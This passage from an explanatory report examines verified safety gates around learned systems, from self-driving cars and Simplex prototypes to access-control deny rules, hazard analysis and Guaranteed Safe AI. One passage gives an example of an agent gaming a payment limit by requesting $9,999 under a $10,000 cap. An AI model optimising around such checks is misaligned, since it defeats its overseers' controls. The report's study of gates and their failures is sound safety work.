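4. The gap must make up the difference, 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

This is the rover's stopping distance from the Simplex example, with a response time and a moving obstacle added. If the gap gets too small, the car must use its fallback, which is to respond within ρ and brake at b_min or harder.

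The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 m |
| The rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 36.3 m |
| The response takes 0.5 s instead of 1 s | 40.4 m |
| The front car brakes at 6 m/s² at most, instead of 8 | 48.2 m |

A developer who assumes the rear car can brake at 6 m/s² can let it follow 20 metres closer. But if the road is wet and the car manages only 4 m/s², then in an emergency stop it hits the front car at about 12.7 metres per second (46 km/h), even if it responds exactly as the formula allows. The crash happens even though the gate enforced its condition correctly. The safety claim therefore depends mostly on the parameters, which the developer has to support with evidence about brakes, tyres and road surfaces.

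Mobileye builds the rules into the driving software it sells to carmakers. The engineering association IEEE published a related standard, IEEE 2846, in 2022. It sets out which assumptions about other road users a developer has to consider, such as how hard the car ahead might brake, but it doesn't make RSS compulsory or fix the numbers. In the 2025 edition of their report, Bloomfield and Rushby list RSS as one of several such safety functions, along with the "Safety Force Field" and REDriver, which checks a car's planned path against Chinese traffic law. They don't rest the whole car's safety on any of the three, because of where these functions get their information.

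### The perception problem

To apply the formula, the gate needs the distance and speed of the car ahead. In these designs it takes them from the same picture of the surroundings that the main driving system uses, which machine learning builds from sensor data. If the perception software misses a pedestrian, the planner proposes to drive on and the gate allows it, because both use a picture with nobody in the way. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers can verify such a gate but can't assure the system, since a correct check on a false picture gives no protection. This is the most direct form of the common-cause failure described in an earlier section.

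Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the difficulty with an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle in Arizona in March 2018. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and classified her as a vehicle. Its lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, classified her as "other", then as a vehicle, then alternated between the two for about a second. The classification changed to bicycle at 2.6 seconds, to unknown at 1.5 seconds, and back to bicycle at 1.2 seconds. The software relied on one sensor and then another, so it never settled on a prediction of her path. A rule about safe distances would have had no steady estimate of her speed or direction to use. Bloomfield and Rushby say that Uber's way of combining the sensors was particularly poor and that developers now use better methods, but that nobody knows how to assure those either.

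Researchers have worked hard on the narrower problem of networks changing their answers when an image changes slightly. A few small stickers on a traffic sign may be enough to cause this. Methods that guarantee stable answers exist, but only for fairly simple networks, and a car's object detector is too big for them. Even a guarantee of stability would not show that the answers are correct, which is what matters. Some developers train a single network to turn camera images into driving commands, which may leave no list of objects for a gate to check.

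### Separate sensors for the gate

Bloomfield and Rushby's first answer is to give the gate its own view of the surroundings, from separate sensors or at least from different software. This view can be much simpler than the main system's. The main system has to tell a cyclist from a pedestrian and notice which way a driver is looking, because it has to predict what they will do. The gate could just detect that something is there and draw a box around it with a wide margin.

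This probably makes the car safer, but it adds little that a safety case can rely on. Nobody can show that the two pictures fail independently, and some scenes are hard for every system. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a pedestrian thrown under the wheels of a Cruise robotaxi, and doubt that any test set would have included that. New cases of this kind keep appearing however many developers collect. The two pictures will also sometimes disagree. If the gate acts on every disagreement, the car will keep braking unnecessarily, but if the designers merge the pictures to avoid this, they are combining sensors again, which is where Uber's software failed.

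Bloomfield and Rushby prefer a design that keeps a single picture of the world and works from that picture to the sensors. The system predicts what its sensors should report next and corrects the picture when the prediction is wrong. Suppose a car some way ahead, which the system has tracked for a while, suddenly vanishes. A conventional detector simply stops listing it. A predictive system registers a large error, and a slower process might infer that something unseen, such as a white truck against white clouds, has come between the two cars. The system's own car can then change lanes as a precaution. Even for this design, Bloomfield and Rushby claim only modest confidence, very roughly one failure in a million, while they want one in a billion for fatal accidents.

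### Layered guards

The second reply is to layer the guards, as described earlier, until the last one uses no machine learning. Many cars already have something close to such a guard in automatic emergency braking, which stops the car for an obstruction without deciding what the obstruction is. (Some versions do use machine learning, and those would not qualify.)

The safety claim then covers only what the last guard can prevent. One study sorted 5.9 million accidents with human drivers into 37 categories, only some of which are forward collisions. Tests by the American Automobile Association found that current emergency braking helps somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against side-on collisions at junctions. Some harms involve no collision, such as the dozens of incidents San Francisco has reported in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews. Bloomfield and Rushby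 counter that a guard acting in the last second doesn't need information about how the danger arose, because the only useful responses are to brake or to swerve. A small set of simple guards would then be enough, provided engineers could show that the guards always select the right response.

A last guard is also crude. Suppose the main system detects an object ahead, classifies it as an empty cardboard box, and prepares to drive over it. The last guard detects an unclassified obstruction and brakes hard. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow the idea of an intermediate layer from nuclear plants. In a car, this layer could be RSS or a gate with its own learned perception. It would also detect an unclassified obstruction, but early enough to change lanes.

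Of the three replies, this one helps a safety case most, because it is the only one in which the final claim doesn't rest on the learned components. But the main system has to predict when the last guard would react and avoid manoeuvres that would trigger it, even safe ones.

### Very small operating domains

An operational design domain is the set of circumstances in which a vehicle is allowed to drive itself, such as a motorway in dry weather. Restricting the domain removes hazards, which makes the safety case easier. Bloomfield and Rushby's third reply takes this further by using "micro" domains, each with its own last guard. In slow traffic, a forward radar that triggers the brakes might be enough. On an open highway, the guard has to detect hazards farther away, so it could use cameras with conventional image processing and slow the car in response. A detector determines which domain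 the car is in and selects the guard.

A specialised guard should give fewer false alarms and gentler interventions than one guard for all roads, so designers could rely on conventional guards in more places. But the detector that selects the guard then becomes part of the trusted base. If it selects the slow-traffic guard at highway speed, the radar may pick up a stationary car too late for the vehicle to stop. Bloomfield and Rushby think the detector's job is fairly simple and consider it "conceivable" that it could work without AI. The approach is a research proposal, and it doesn't help at a busy junction, where no simple guard works well.

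### Two prototypes

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built two small machines, each controlled by a neural network and constrained by a Simplex gate. In each, the network runs in one virtual machine, and the gate and the fallback run in another on the same chip. A hypervisor, a small program beneath the operating systems, divides the hardware between them. Only the gate's virtual machine can send commands to the motors, which satisfies the no-bypass condition as long as the hypervisor works.

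The first machine balances a rod upright on the end of a rotating arm. From the angles and speeds of the rod and the arm, the gate computes an instability index, which is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region from which the fallback, a conventional controller, should be able to recover. The fallback takes over when the index reaches 1 and returns control to the network when the index drops below 0.1. When someone pushed the rod hard, the network drove it towards a fall, and the fallback kept it from falling. The gate also checks that the network's commands arrive on time. The gate runs every 2 milliseconds and the control loop every 4. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest round trip through the network took 3.976 milliseconds, just inside the limit.

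The Simplex proof requires the gate to predict the next state before it passes a command. Nesti and colleagues left this prediction out because the processor had little time to spare and their estimate of the recoverable region was much smaller than the real one. They write that no command in their experiments moved the rod beyond recovery, but that other designers should account for the possibility. For this machine, the claim that the fallback can always recover therefore rests on tests and a safety margin rather than on the Simplex proof.

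The second machine is a small rover that drives down a 20-metre stretch of corridor with two bends. It carries a camera and a lidar. The gate uses only the lidar, because a lidar measures distance directly, while a camera image needs interpreting and depends on the light. Ordinary software reduces up to 300,000 laser points to three distances, one straight ahead and one at 45 degrees to each side. The gate defines three zones by distance. When an obstacle enters the outermost zone, the gate limits the rover to 1.5 metres per second, and in the middle zone it lowers the limit to 1 metre per second. In the innermost zone it stops the rover until a person restarts it. The lidar delivers a new scan every 100 milliseconds, and this interval determines the timing of the rest of the system.

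Nesti and colleagues drove the rover at a wall at nearly its top speed of about 3 metres per second, and it stopped in time. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the gate triggered a stop within one scan. To imitate a cyber-attack, they doubled the network's speed commands. The rover began to weave because the network had never been trained at that speed, but the gate slowed the rover near the walls, and the rover finished the course.

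The rover shows that a gate can avoid learned perception if the condition needs only the distance to the nearest surface. Nesti and colleagues tuned the zones by experiment because the wheels slid on the floor. They kept the side zones small, since wider ones would have caused constant false stops in a corridor two metres wide, and justified this partly on the grounds that the network's output never exceeds 1 metre per second. That justification relies on the untrusted side, and the simulated attack removed that limit. The rover still reached the end, but this was a single reported run. The gate's side also runs a version of Linux and a large robotics toolkit that sometimes behaved unexpectedly, so the trusted base includes far more than three zones and a speed limit.

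### What remains unverified

A car in traffic needs more than three distances. It has to know which objects are vehicles, which lane they are in and how fast they are moving. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda from October 2026, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues propose that learned perception produce an explicit "symbolic world model", a list of objects with their positions and relations that conventional software can check. A Simplex layer with a verified fallback would sit underneath.

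Engineers could then verify the rules, the interfaces and the fallback, but not whether the list matches the road. Zheng and colleagues expect sensor noise, hidden objects and conditions unlike the training data to affect the list, and they warn against treating it as the truth. They don't expect verification of the perception model itself to solve this soon, because formal methods scale badly to large networks and an excellent benchmark score doesn't show that the whole vehicle behaves safely. They also name other open problems, including how to combine test results with proofs in one argument and how to keep a certificate valid as the model and its surroundings change.

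They suggest that the perception system should output more than a label such as "pedestrian". It should add the evidence for the label, an estimate of the uncertainty and the conditions under which that estimate holds, and it should be able to label an object "unknown". A gate can have a rule for unknown objects. For example, it could treat each one as stationary, which in the RSS example means keeping 81.5 metres away instead of 56.5. But no rule applies to a pedestrian the perception system misses entirely, and only a last guard with its own sensor could still brake for her.

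## How do we know that the conditions are the right ones?

A proof that a gate enforces its conditions is no evidence that the conditions are right. For example, if the minimum following distance was calculated for better brakes than the car has, a verified gate will reliably enforce a distance that is too short.

A set of conditions can be wrong in three ways. A condition may forbid legitimate work, so the work stops and staff start looking for a way around the gate. A condition may be vacuous, meaning it applies to no actual case, so people count on protection they don't have. Or a hazard may have no condition covering it, so the gate lets the harm through even when it works as designed.

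### An audit of hand-written deny rules

Access-control systems decide who may read, send or change which documents. Designers increasingly let a trained model make some of these decisions, and put a gate behind it that always refuses certain requests. Someone has to specify those requests, usually by reading the organisation's policy and turning its prohibitions into "deny rules". *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, a preprint by Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026), measured how often such rules are wrong.

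They call a deny rule sound if it refuses nothing that the policy allows. Wan and colleagues' theorem instead uses setwise soundness, which means that a gate admits nothing unsafe. A gate that refuses every request is setwise sound, but its one rule is unsound if the policy allows at least one request.

The audit used five public policies that other people had written. Each has a description in English and a set of formal rules that a computer can evaluate, and the audit treats the formal rules as the true policy. It went as follows:

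1. A rule writer read only the English description and turned every sentence that looked like a prohibition into a deny rule.
2. The rules were then frozen, so that nobody could adjust them after seeing the results.
3. A program compared each deny rule with every possible request under the policy, from 1,008 requests for the smallest policy to 794,250 for the largest. A single request that the deny rule refuses and the policy allows makes the rule unsound.

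Exhaustively checking all the first writer's rules took about a tenth of a second on a 2014 laptop, once the program had loaded the policies. Random testing would be much less reliable. If a rule wrongly refuses 400 of 600,000 possible requests, a test with 1,000 random requests has about an even chance of missing the error.

The first rule writer was one of the authors and had seen the audit's verdicts. To check whether the results depended on that person, Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati gave the same task to three language models, showing them only the descriptions and the names of the available attributes.

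Some deny rules were bad simply because the policy did not support them. For example, one policy contains the sentence "The author of an item can read it", which a careless writer might turn into a rule that refuses everyone else. So Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati made a separate count of the rules that came from an explicit restriction, meaning a sentence with "only", "except" or "unless". Such sentences occur in only two of the five policies, E-Document (a document service shared by several organisations) and Workforce (a similar system for managing staff and jobs).

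| Rule writer | Unsound rules from explicit restrictions | Vacuous rules | Legitimate E-Document requests refused | Legitimate Workforce requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | 16 of 23 (0.70) | 0 | 51.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 of 36 (0.50) | 4 | 15.9% | 54.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22 of 38 (0.58) | 5 | 26.5% | 59.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 23 of 35 (0.66) | 3 | 70.2% | 78.0% |

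The last two columns show what would have happened if somebody had installed each writer's full set of rules without checking it. The gate would have refused between 16% and 78% of the requests the policy allows. No error message would have appeared, and from outside the refusals would have looked like a cautious model's decisions.

These rates come from two policies and four rule writers, three of them models from one developer, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is elsewhere. But the writers often went wrong on the same sentences. For fifteen sentences, every writer who used the sentence produced an unsound rule from it, which suggests that the problem comes from how people write policies.

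### Why a faithful rule can still be wrong

One E-Document sentence reads, "Only members of the sales department can send, view, or search invoices." All four writers turned it into a rule that refuses these actions to people outside sales. All four rules were unsound because another rule in the policy lets auditors at the same bank read invoices. Whoever wrote the sentence was thinking of one subsection, but the policy allows a request if any of its rules allows it.

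Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati traced 137,454 wrongly refused requests to the formal rules that allow them. In 97% of cases, a rule other than the one the writer had transcribed allowed the request, and in 86%, only rules in other subsections allowed it.

A writer who notices the problem can still fail to fix it. Claude Opus 5.5 limited many of its rules to the organisation named in the section heading, but half of its rules were still unsound. When Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati added that limit to all 79 unsound rules, doing so repaired just 11. The "only" usually applied to a subsection, and the system has no attribute for the subsection a request belongs to.

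The invoice company could make the same mistake. "Pay only listed suppliers" is a good rule in the purchasing chapter of its handbook. If the company later has the agent send customers the refunds that another chapter requires, the gate will block them all.

The check can show that two statements contradict each other, but not which one is wrong. The bank may have wanted only the sales department to see invoices, in which case the rule for auditors was the mistake. The audit resolves such conflicts by treating the formal rules as correct. If a company has no formal policy, only its finance director's intentions, the check can't be run until somebody writes those intentions down.

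### Rules that apply to nothing

Of the 113 rules that the three language models wrote, 12 were vacuous, meaning they blocked nothing. For example, an E-Document sentence restricts what "Registered Private Receivers" may do, but all 16 private receivers in the system are unregistered, so the rule blocks nobody. A vacuous rule automatically passes the soundness check because it can't block anything legitimate. Moon and Varshney's screening tests let a vacuous condition through in much the same way.

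Wording can also make a rule vacuous. To test this, Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati wrote six rules using the everyday names in the descriptions, such as "create", where the system has only "createOneTimeWorkOrder" and a similar action for recurring orders. All six rules were sound but vacuous.

Their remedy is to report how many requests each rule covers, which the same run of the program provides. Both results hold only for the data at the time of the run. If one of the 16 receivers registers tomorrow, the rule about registered receivers will start to refuse requests, and nobody will have checked whether it refuses the right ones. So the company has to repeat both checks whenever it adds users, documents or rules.

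### What the gate leaves to the model

Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati also prove a short lemma about what a gate with deny rules can do. They assume that the gate receives accurate information about each request, that its code is correct and that it runs on every request.

- If a deny rule covers a request, the gate refuses it, whatever the model decided.
- If no deny rule covers a request, the gate passes on the model's decision unchanged. So among unsafe requests that no rule covers, the share that gets through is exactly the same with the gate as without it.

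The proof takes a few lines, and Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati don't present it as a discovery. The second half still matters for a safety case, because a verified gate makes a system safer only for the requests that somebody thought to name, and it is easy to assume wrongly that the benefit is more general.

In the audit, the enforced rules often covered only a small part of the requests that a policy forbids. Once the unsound rules were removed, the remaining ones refused no legitimate requests, but for E-Document they covered at most 3% of the forbidden ones. Safety for the rest depended entirely on the model. Coverage was higher for Workforce, at 15% to 50%.

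Broader rules cover more but are more likely to be wrong. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati took the sound rules that the author had based on explicit restrictions and dropped one qualification at a time. Of the 21 broader rules this produced, 14 were unsound.

The invoice company avoids part of this problem by listing what it allows. Its first condition blocks payments to anyone not on the list, including thieves nobody has thought of. But the gate also blocks payments to each new supplier until a clerk adds it, and it does not stop fraud by a listed supplier.

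### Finding the missing conditions

Engineers use hazard analysis to find hazards that no condition covers. They start from the harms they want to prevent and work backwards to what could cause them. Traditionally they looked for parts that might break. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that many failures of complex systems come instead from unexpected interactions among parts that each meet their requirements.

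One example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up on its first flight in 1996. It reused guidance software that had been written for Ariane 4 and had worked there. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster, which made a number too large for the software to store, and the guidance computers shut down, as they were designed to do after such an error.

Something similar could happen at the invoice company. The agent proposes a payment to a new supplier, and the gate refuses it because the supplier is not on the list. A clerk phones the supplier to confirm the account, pays the invoice by hand and adds the supplier to the list. The next morning the agent still has the invoice recorded as unpaid, so it proposes the payment again. The supplier is now on the list, so the gate allows the payment and the company pays twice, even though the agent, the gate and the clerk all did what they were supposed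 to do.

Bloomfield and Rushby think such failures often happen because engineers draw the system's boundary too narrowly, including the machine and its direct operators but leaving out the wider organisation. An analysis of the agent and the gate alone would miss the double payment, because the clerk is part of the cause. Bloomfield and Rushby expect AI to make the problem worse, because a system that can use ordinary language becomes involved in far more of an organisation's work than its designers may notice.

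System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, looks for these wider causes. It treats safety as a matter of control and proceeds in four steps:

1. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them.
2. They draw a diagram of who or what gives orders to whom, and what information comes back. The diagram includes people, so the finance director and the clerk appear next to the agent, the gate and the bank.
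3. For each order, they ask how it could be dangerous. Somebody might fail to give it, or give it in the wrong circumstances, at the wrong time or in the wrong sequence. An order that takes effect over a period might also stop too soon or continue too long.
4. For each dangerous case, they look for possible causes, such as missing information, and write a requirement that would prevent it.

For the order "pay this invoice", the third step identifies several hazards that the invoice company's conditions don't cover. If nobody pays the heating supplier, it stops delivering. The agent may pay an invoice just before the supplier sends a credit note that cancels half of it. A standing order may keep paying for a contract that has ended. The double payment is an order given in the wrong circumstances, and the fourth step traces it to missing information, because neither the agent nor the gate receives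 data on what the clerk has paid by hand. The company can then add a condition that the gate refuses a second payment for the same invoice, whoever made the first, but the gate needs a record of the clerk's payments to apply it.

Bloomfield and Rushby report that Jatho and colleagues applied STPA to two systems that use machine learning, one that monitors drug prescriptions and one for face recognition in criminal justice, and found hazards in both that nobody had recognised before. This is good evidence that STPA finds hazards people overlook, but not that it finds all of them. Although the questions in the third step are systematic, the answers depend on what the analysts know and can imagine, and no test shows when the list is complete.

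A gap in the list is also more dangerous when an AI model is searching for one. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) warns that a rule that normally tracks harm well can stop doing so once a capable system optimises against it. For example, an agent that knows about the $10,000 limit can ask for $9,999.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to state the harm itself as the condition, and to have a computer work out which actions would cause it. They call this family of approaches Guaranteed Safe AI. It has three parts:

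- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. It can include a limit on risk, which Dalrymple and colleagues think society should set by public deliberation.
- The verifier checks whether the system, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model. It produces a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

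The AI system acts only through outputs that the verifier has approved, so the verifier does the work of a gate.

The invoice company's present conditions need no world model because they are about the payment itself. Suppose the finance director instead wants the company to have less than a 1% chance of losing more than $100,000 to fraud in a year. The payment form doesn't show whether this condition holds, so the verifier would need a model of what thieves can do, which records they can forge and how often clerks make mistakes. The verifier could then refuse a harmful combination of payments that nobody had thought to forbid, as long as the model predicted the loss.

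Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each part. For world models, the lowest level is having none, followed by a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. Higher levels include models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited, and then models that engineers have proved consistent with the laws of physics. For specifications, the levels run from the intuitions of a panel of judges to a complete encoding of everything people might want. Hand-written rules for limited properties, like those of the invoice company, are in between.

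One argument for the approach is that a world model may be much simpler than the AI system it helps to check. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page, but a program that plays chess well may be impossible to understand. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that whether this holds in a given field is an empirical question.

The approach still requires deciding what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that should never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. The researchers reply that most approaches to AI safety share this difficulty because they need some formal statement of what the system should do.

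### Is an adequate world model out of reach?

The main objection is that the world is too complicated to model well enough. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used program for testing software, argues that somebody still has to show that a world model matches reality. He would rather they spent that time asking directly what could go wrong. Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* advises extreme scepticism about claims that formal verification will soon give strong guarantees against major AI threats.

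Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong at each step, and a proof covers 1,000 steps, the system should meet its specification with probability at least 0.9999^1,000, or about 90%. The arithmetic is correct, but somebody has to justify the 1 in 10,000 figure, which is what the critics doubt.

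Their second reply is that an AI system could be a serious danger only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, which would mean that good models of the world are possible. But the system's knowledge might be stored in a network that nobody can audit. A verifier also has to rule out every harmful plan, while an attacker needs only one that works.

The third reply is that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Hatfield-Dodds's direct analysis of threats would rest on assumptions too. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't show that the resulting model will be accurate enough for a useful guarantee.

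Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* adds that a world model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is right whether the temperature turns out to be 20 or 45. Engineers call such a model a sound overapproximation because it allows for everything that can happen and perhaps for much that can't. The rover calculation worked the same way, since it assumed that the obstacle was as close as the sensors allowed.

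An overapproximation can also be too cautious to be useful. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people as free to do anything within some set of behaviours, then proving safety for each behaviour in the set. This is feasible for the invoice company, because payments stay limited to the payee list whatever invoice a thief sends. It works much less well for a system that talks to people. If the model allows a reader to react to a message in any way at all, the verifier can't approve any message. A narrower model would need a reliable account of human psychology. One commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone would produce that, and another called the idea that useful overapproximations are feasible "risible" and the whole programme "vaporware".

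A dispute about DNA synthesis shows how far the two sides differ in practice. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that machines which make DNA should be provably unable to make dangerous sequences. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean that the machine would prove each sequence safe for humans, and said this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied in the discussion of Ammann's post that a safety board would list the approved sequences and the machine would only have to refuse all others. That is quite feasible and needs no model of biology. The list works like the invoice company's payee list, and whether it is right depends on the board's judgement.

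The approach seems strongest where the relevant part of the world is small and well understood, as with software and some machines, and weakest where the harm depends on how people or societies respond. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates use the well-understood problems to show that guarantees are feasible, but use the problems involving people and societies to show that they are necessary. Ammann claims that the approach deserves serious investment, but not that it will certainly succeed or deal with every risk from AI. Bloomfield and Rushby also want strong assurance, but consider the proposals speculative.

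### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. Ammann, its director, published a revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. According to that plan, the programme's original aims were to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verified "gatekeepers".

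The programme has since given up part of that aim. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so he saw less value in paying a team to train specialised ones. ARIA moved the £18 million reserved for that team to tools for writing and checking mathematical models and proofs. Ammann added that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. ARIA also cancelled the next round of funding for physical applications such as energy networks, but let the first projects finish.

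The focus is now on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight funded projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* describes a £20 million call that pays teams to build software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. Other teams then try to break the software. In an earlier American programme, formally verified software on real systems, including a helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by testers.

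ARIA attributes its change of plan to the pace of AI and the prospects for international agreement, so the change does not amount to an admission that world models are out of reach. But it postpones the hardest test, which is whether anyone can adequately model something like an energy market or a hospital. A program's behaviour is far easier to model, so a proof that a firewall is secure will not settle that question.

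### What people can learn by reading a condition

As AI systems take over writing proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. Outsiders can help if these are readable. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that regulators and the public can challenge a written specification and its assumptions, but not the weights of a neural network.

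But every unsound rule in the audit came from a plain English sentence anyone could read. A reader could have compared the invoice rule with its source and found no difference, because the conflicting rule for auditors was elsewhere. Reading the rule about registered receivers would not have revealed that no receivers were registered. Reading the existing conditions also can't reveal a missing one.

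Reviewers therefore need concrete cases as well as the text of a condition, because a case is often easier to judge than a rule. The audit's program produces a case for each unsound rule, such as a sales manager who would be refused a stock request that the policy allows. Ammann's programme funds tools that search for such counterexamples and for hidden assumptions.

The invoice company can do a simple version of this itself. Before it switches the gate on, it can run last year's 100,000 payments through the conditions and give the finance director a list of the payments the gate would have refused. If the list includes the annual tax payment, she will know a condition is wrong. She should also see how many payments each condition stopped, though a condition may have stopped none only because no thief tested it last year. Neither the list nor the counts will show her a kind of fraud that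 the company has never suffered, so she still needs the hazard analysis.

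## What capability is given up, and when is that worth it?

Every payment on the finance director's list of refusals costs the company something, including the payments that the gate was right to refuse. A clerk has to look at each one, and the supplier waits for its money. A gate has four kinds of cost:

- It refuses some actions that would have been safe.
- The conditions rule out some tasks entirely. For example, the invoice agent can't pay a new supplier on the day its first invoice arrives.
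- Work that the gate allows may take longer.
- Engineers have to build the gate, verify it and keep its conditions up to date.

A single score tends to combine these losses of capability. CaMeL's low score on ordinary tasks, for example, probably reflects both safe calls that a policy refused and tasks that no plan written in advance could handle. Some refusals, such as those caused by the unsound deny rules in the access-control audit, add no safety, and an organisation could avoid them by correcting the rules.

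### One driving model with and without a guard

In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) measured several of these capability losses in simulation. They attached a guard to TFv6, a neural network that turns camera, lidar and radar data into driving commands, and left the network unchanged. The guard's five rules cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians, and steering too sharply for the car's speed. The obstacle rule uses a version of the RSS safe distance. When a command breaks a rule, the guard substitutes the nearest command that follows all five.

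The main test has 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair put the same hazard on the same road, but only one uses objects and layouts familiar from training. On the unfamiliar routes, the guard raised the share of routes the car completed cleanly from 70.7% to 81.3%. It lowered the share from 93.3% to 92.3% on the familiar routes, and from 99.0% to 94.8% on a second set of familiar scenarios.

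The car gave up mostly time in exchange for safety. Collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, and collisions with fixed objects from 15.0% to 7.7%. But the share of routes on which the car drove too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0%, and timeouts rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. When the network planned a path into the oncoming lane, the guard could reject the plan but not find a better one, so it had no acceptable command left and stopped the car.

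These results are encouraging, but the figures without the guard come from a public leaderboard, so some of the difference may be variation between runs. The guard also gets most of its information from the network it is guarding, so a safety case couldn't give it full credit.

### Refusals that no gate can avoid

Better rules would remove some needless refusals, but Wan and colleagues prove in their second theorem that others will remain whenever the gate receives nearly the same information in a safe situation as in a dangerous one.

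Suppose a supplier e-mails the invoice company to say that its bank account has changed. Paying the new account is safe if the e-mail is genuine and unsafe if it is forged. The theorem relates three quantities:

- The risk, α, is the probability that the gate allows the payment when the e-mail is forged.
- The shortfall in usefulness, β, is the probability that the gate refuses the payment when the e-mail is genuine.
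- The distinguishability, δ, measures how differently the two situations appear in the information the gate has. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two situations give to any one event the gate could observe. It is 0 if they always look the same and 1 if the information always gives the answer away.

The theorem says that α + β + δ ≥ 1.

If the risk is 0.01 and the distinguishability is 0.1, the shortfall must be at least 0.89, so the gate can allow at most 11% of the genuine changes. This is because the probability of any event, including the gate allowing the payment, can differ by at most δ = 0.1 between forged and genuine e-mails. If the gate allows the payment for 1% of forged e-mails, it can do so for at most 1% + 10% = 11% of genuine ones.

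The proof applies to any gate, however sophisticated, and the same arithmetic limits a language model that decides alone from the same e-mail. The model can accept more genuine changes only if it accepts more forgeries or uses information that the gate doesn't have. It often has such information, because designers keep gates simple partly by giving them fewer inputs. The gate on Nesti and colleagues' rover used only a lidar, while the neural network also had a camera.

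Wan and colleagues stress that a system can be safe without telling the two situations apart. The company could rule out the dangerous situation in advance by agreeing with its suppliers that accounts never change by e-mail. It could also pay the old account, which is safe either way, or leave the decision to the clerk. The theorem shows only that the system can't resolve the doubt on the spot when its information is too poor.

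### What better sensing changes

Better information raises the distinguishability, δ, so the gate can allow more at the same risk. If the clerk phones the supplier and δ rises to 0.9, the gate can allow up to 91% of genuine changes instead of 11%. In Wan and colleagues' design, a sound gate with poor sensors refuses more but is no less safe.

Repeating a measurement helps slowly. For one common type of sensor noise, with independent errors, Wan and colleagues derive an upper limit on δ that grows with the square root of the number of readings. Suppose a car must tell an empty cardboard box from a concrete block, and the limit for one reading is 0.1. For 25 readings the limit is 0.5, so with a risk of 0.01 the gate can let the car drive on for at most 51% of the boxes. At ten readings a second, 25 readings take 2.5 seconds, during which a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 50 metres.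 If both objects produce identical readings, waiting doesn't help and the engineers need a different sensor.

### When the invoice gate pays for itself

Suppose each automated payment saves the invoice company $5, and the gate sends 20% of invoices to people. The gate then costs an average of $1 per invoice (20% × $5), or $100,000 a year. Suppose also that a failure, meaning a theft through the agent, costs $5 million without the gate and at most $10,000 with it.

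If the model fails on an invoice with probability p, the gate saves an average of p × $4,990,000 per invoice. The gate costs $1 per invoice, so it pays for itself unless p is below 1 in 4,990,000.

The model might be that good, but the company would struggle to show it. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, the company needs to observe about 3/p payments without a failure. Here that means about 15 million payments, or 150 years of invoices.

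The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Gate's cost per invoice | Break-even failure rate | Clean payments needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.00 | 1 in 5 million | 15 million (150 years) |
| The gate also costs $250,000 to build and lasts five years | $1.50 | 1 in 3.3 million | 10 million (100 years) |
| The gate sends 2% of invoices to people | $0.10 | 1 in 50 million | 150 million (1,500 years) |
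| A failure without the gate costs $50,000 | $1.00 | 1 in 40,000 | 120,000 (14 months) |

The answer is the opposite in the last row. If the company keeps only $50,000 in the account, it can run the agent behind the gate for 14 months and count the forbidden payments it proposes. If the agent proposes none and the company hasn't changed the model, dropping the gate is reasonable. The cost of building the gate matters much less than the size of the possible loss.

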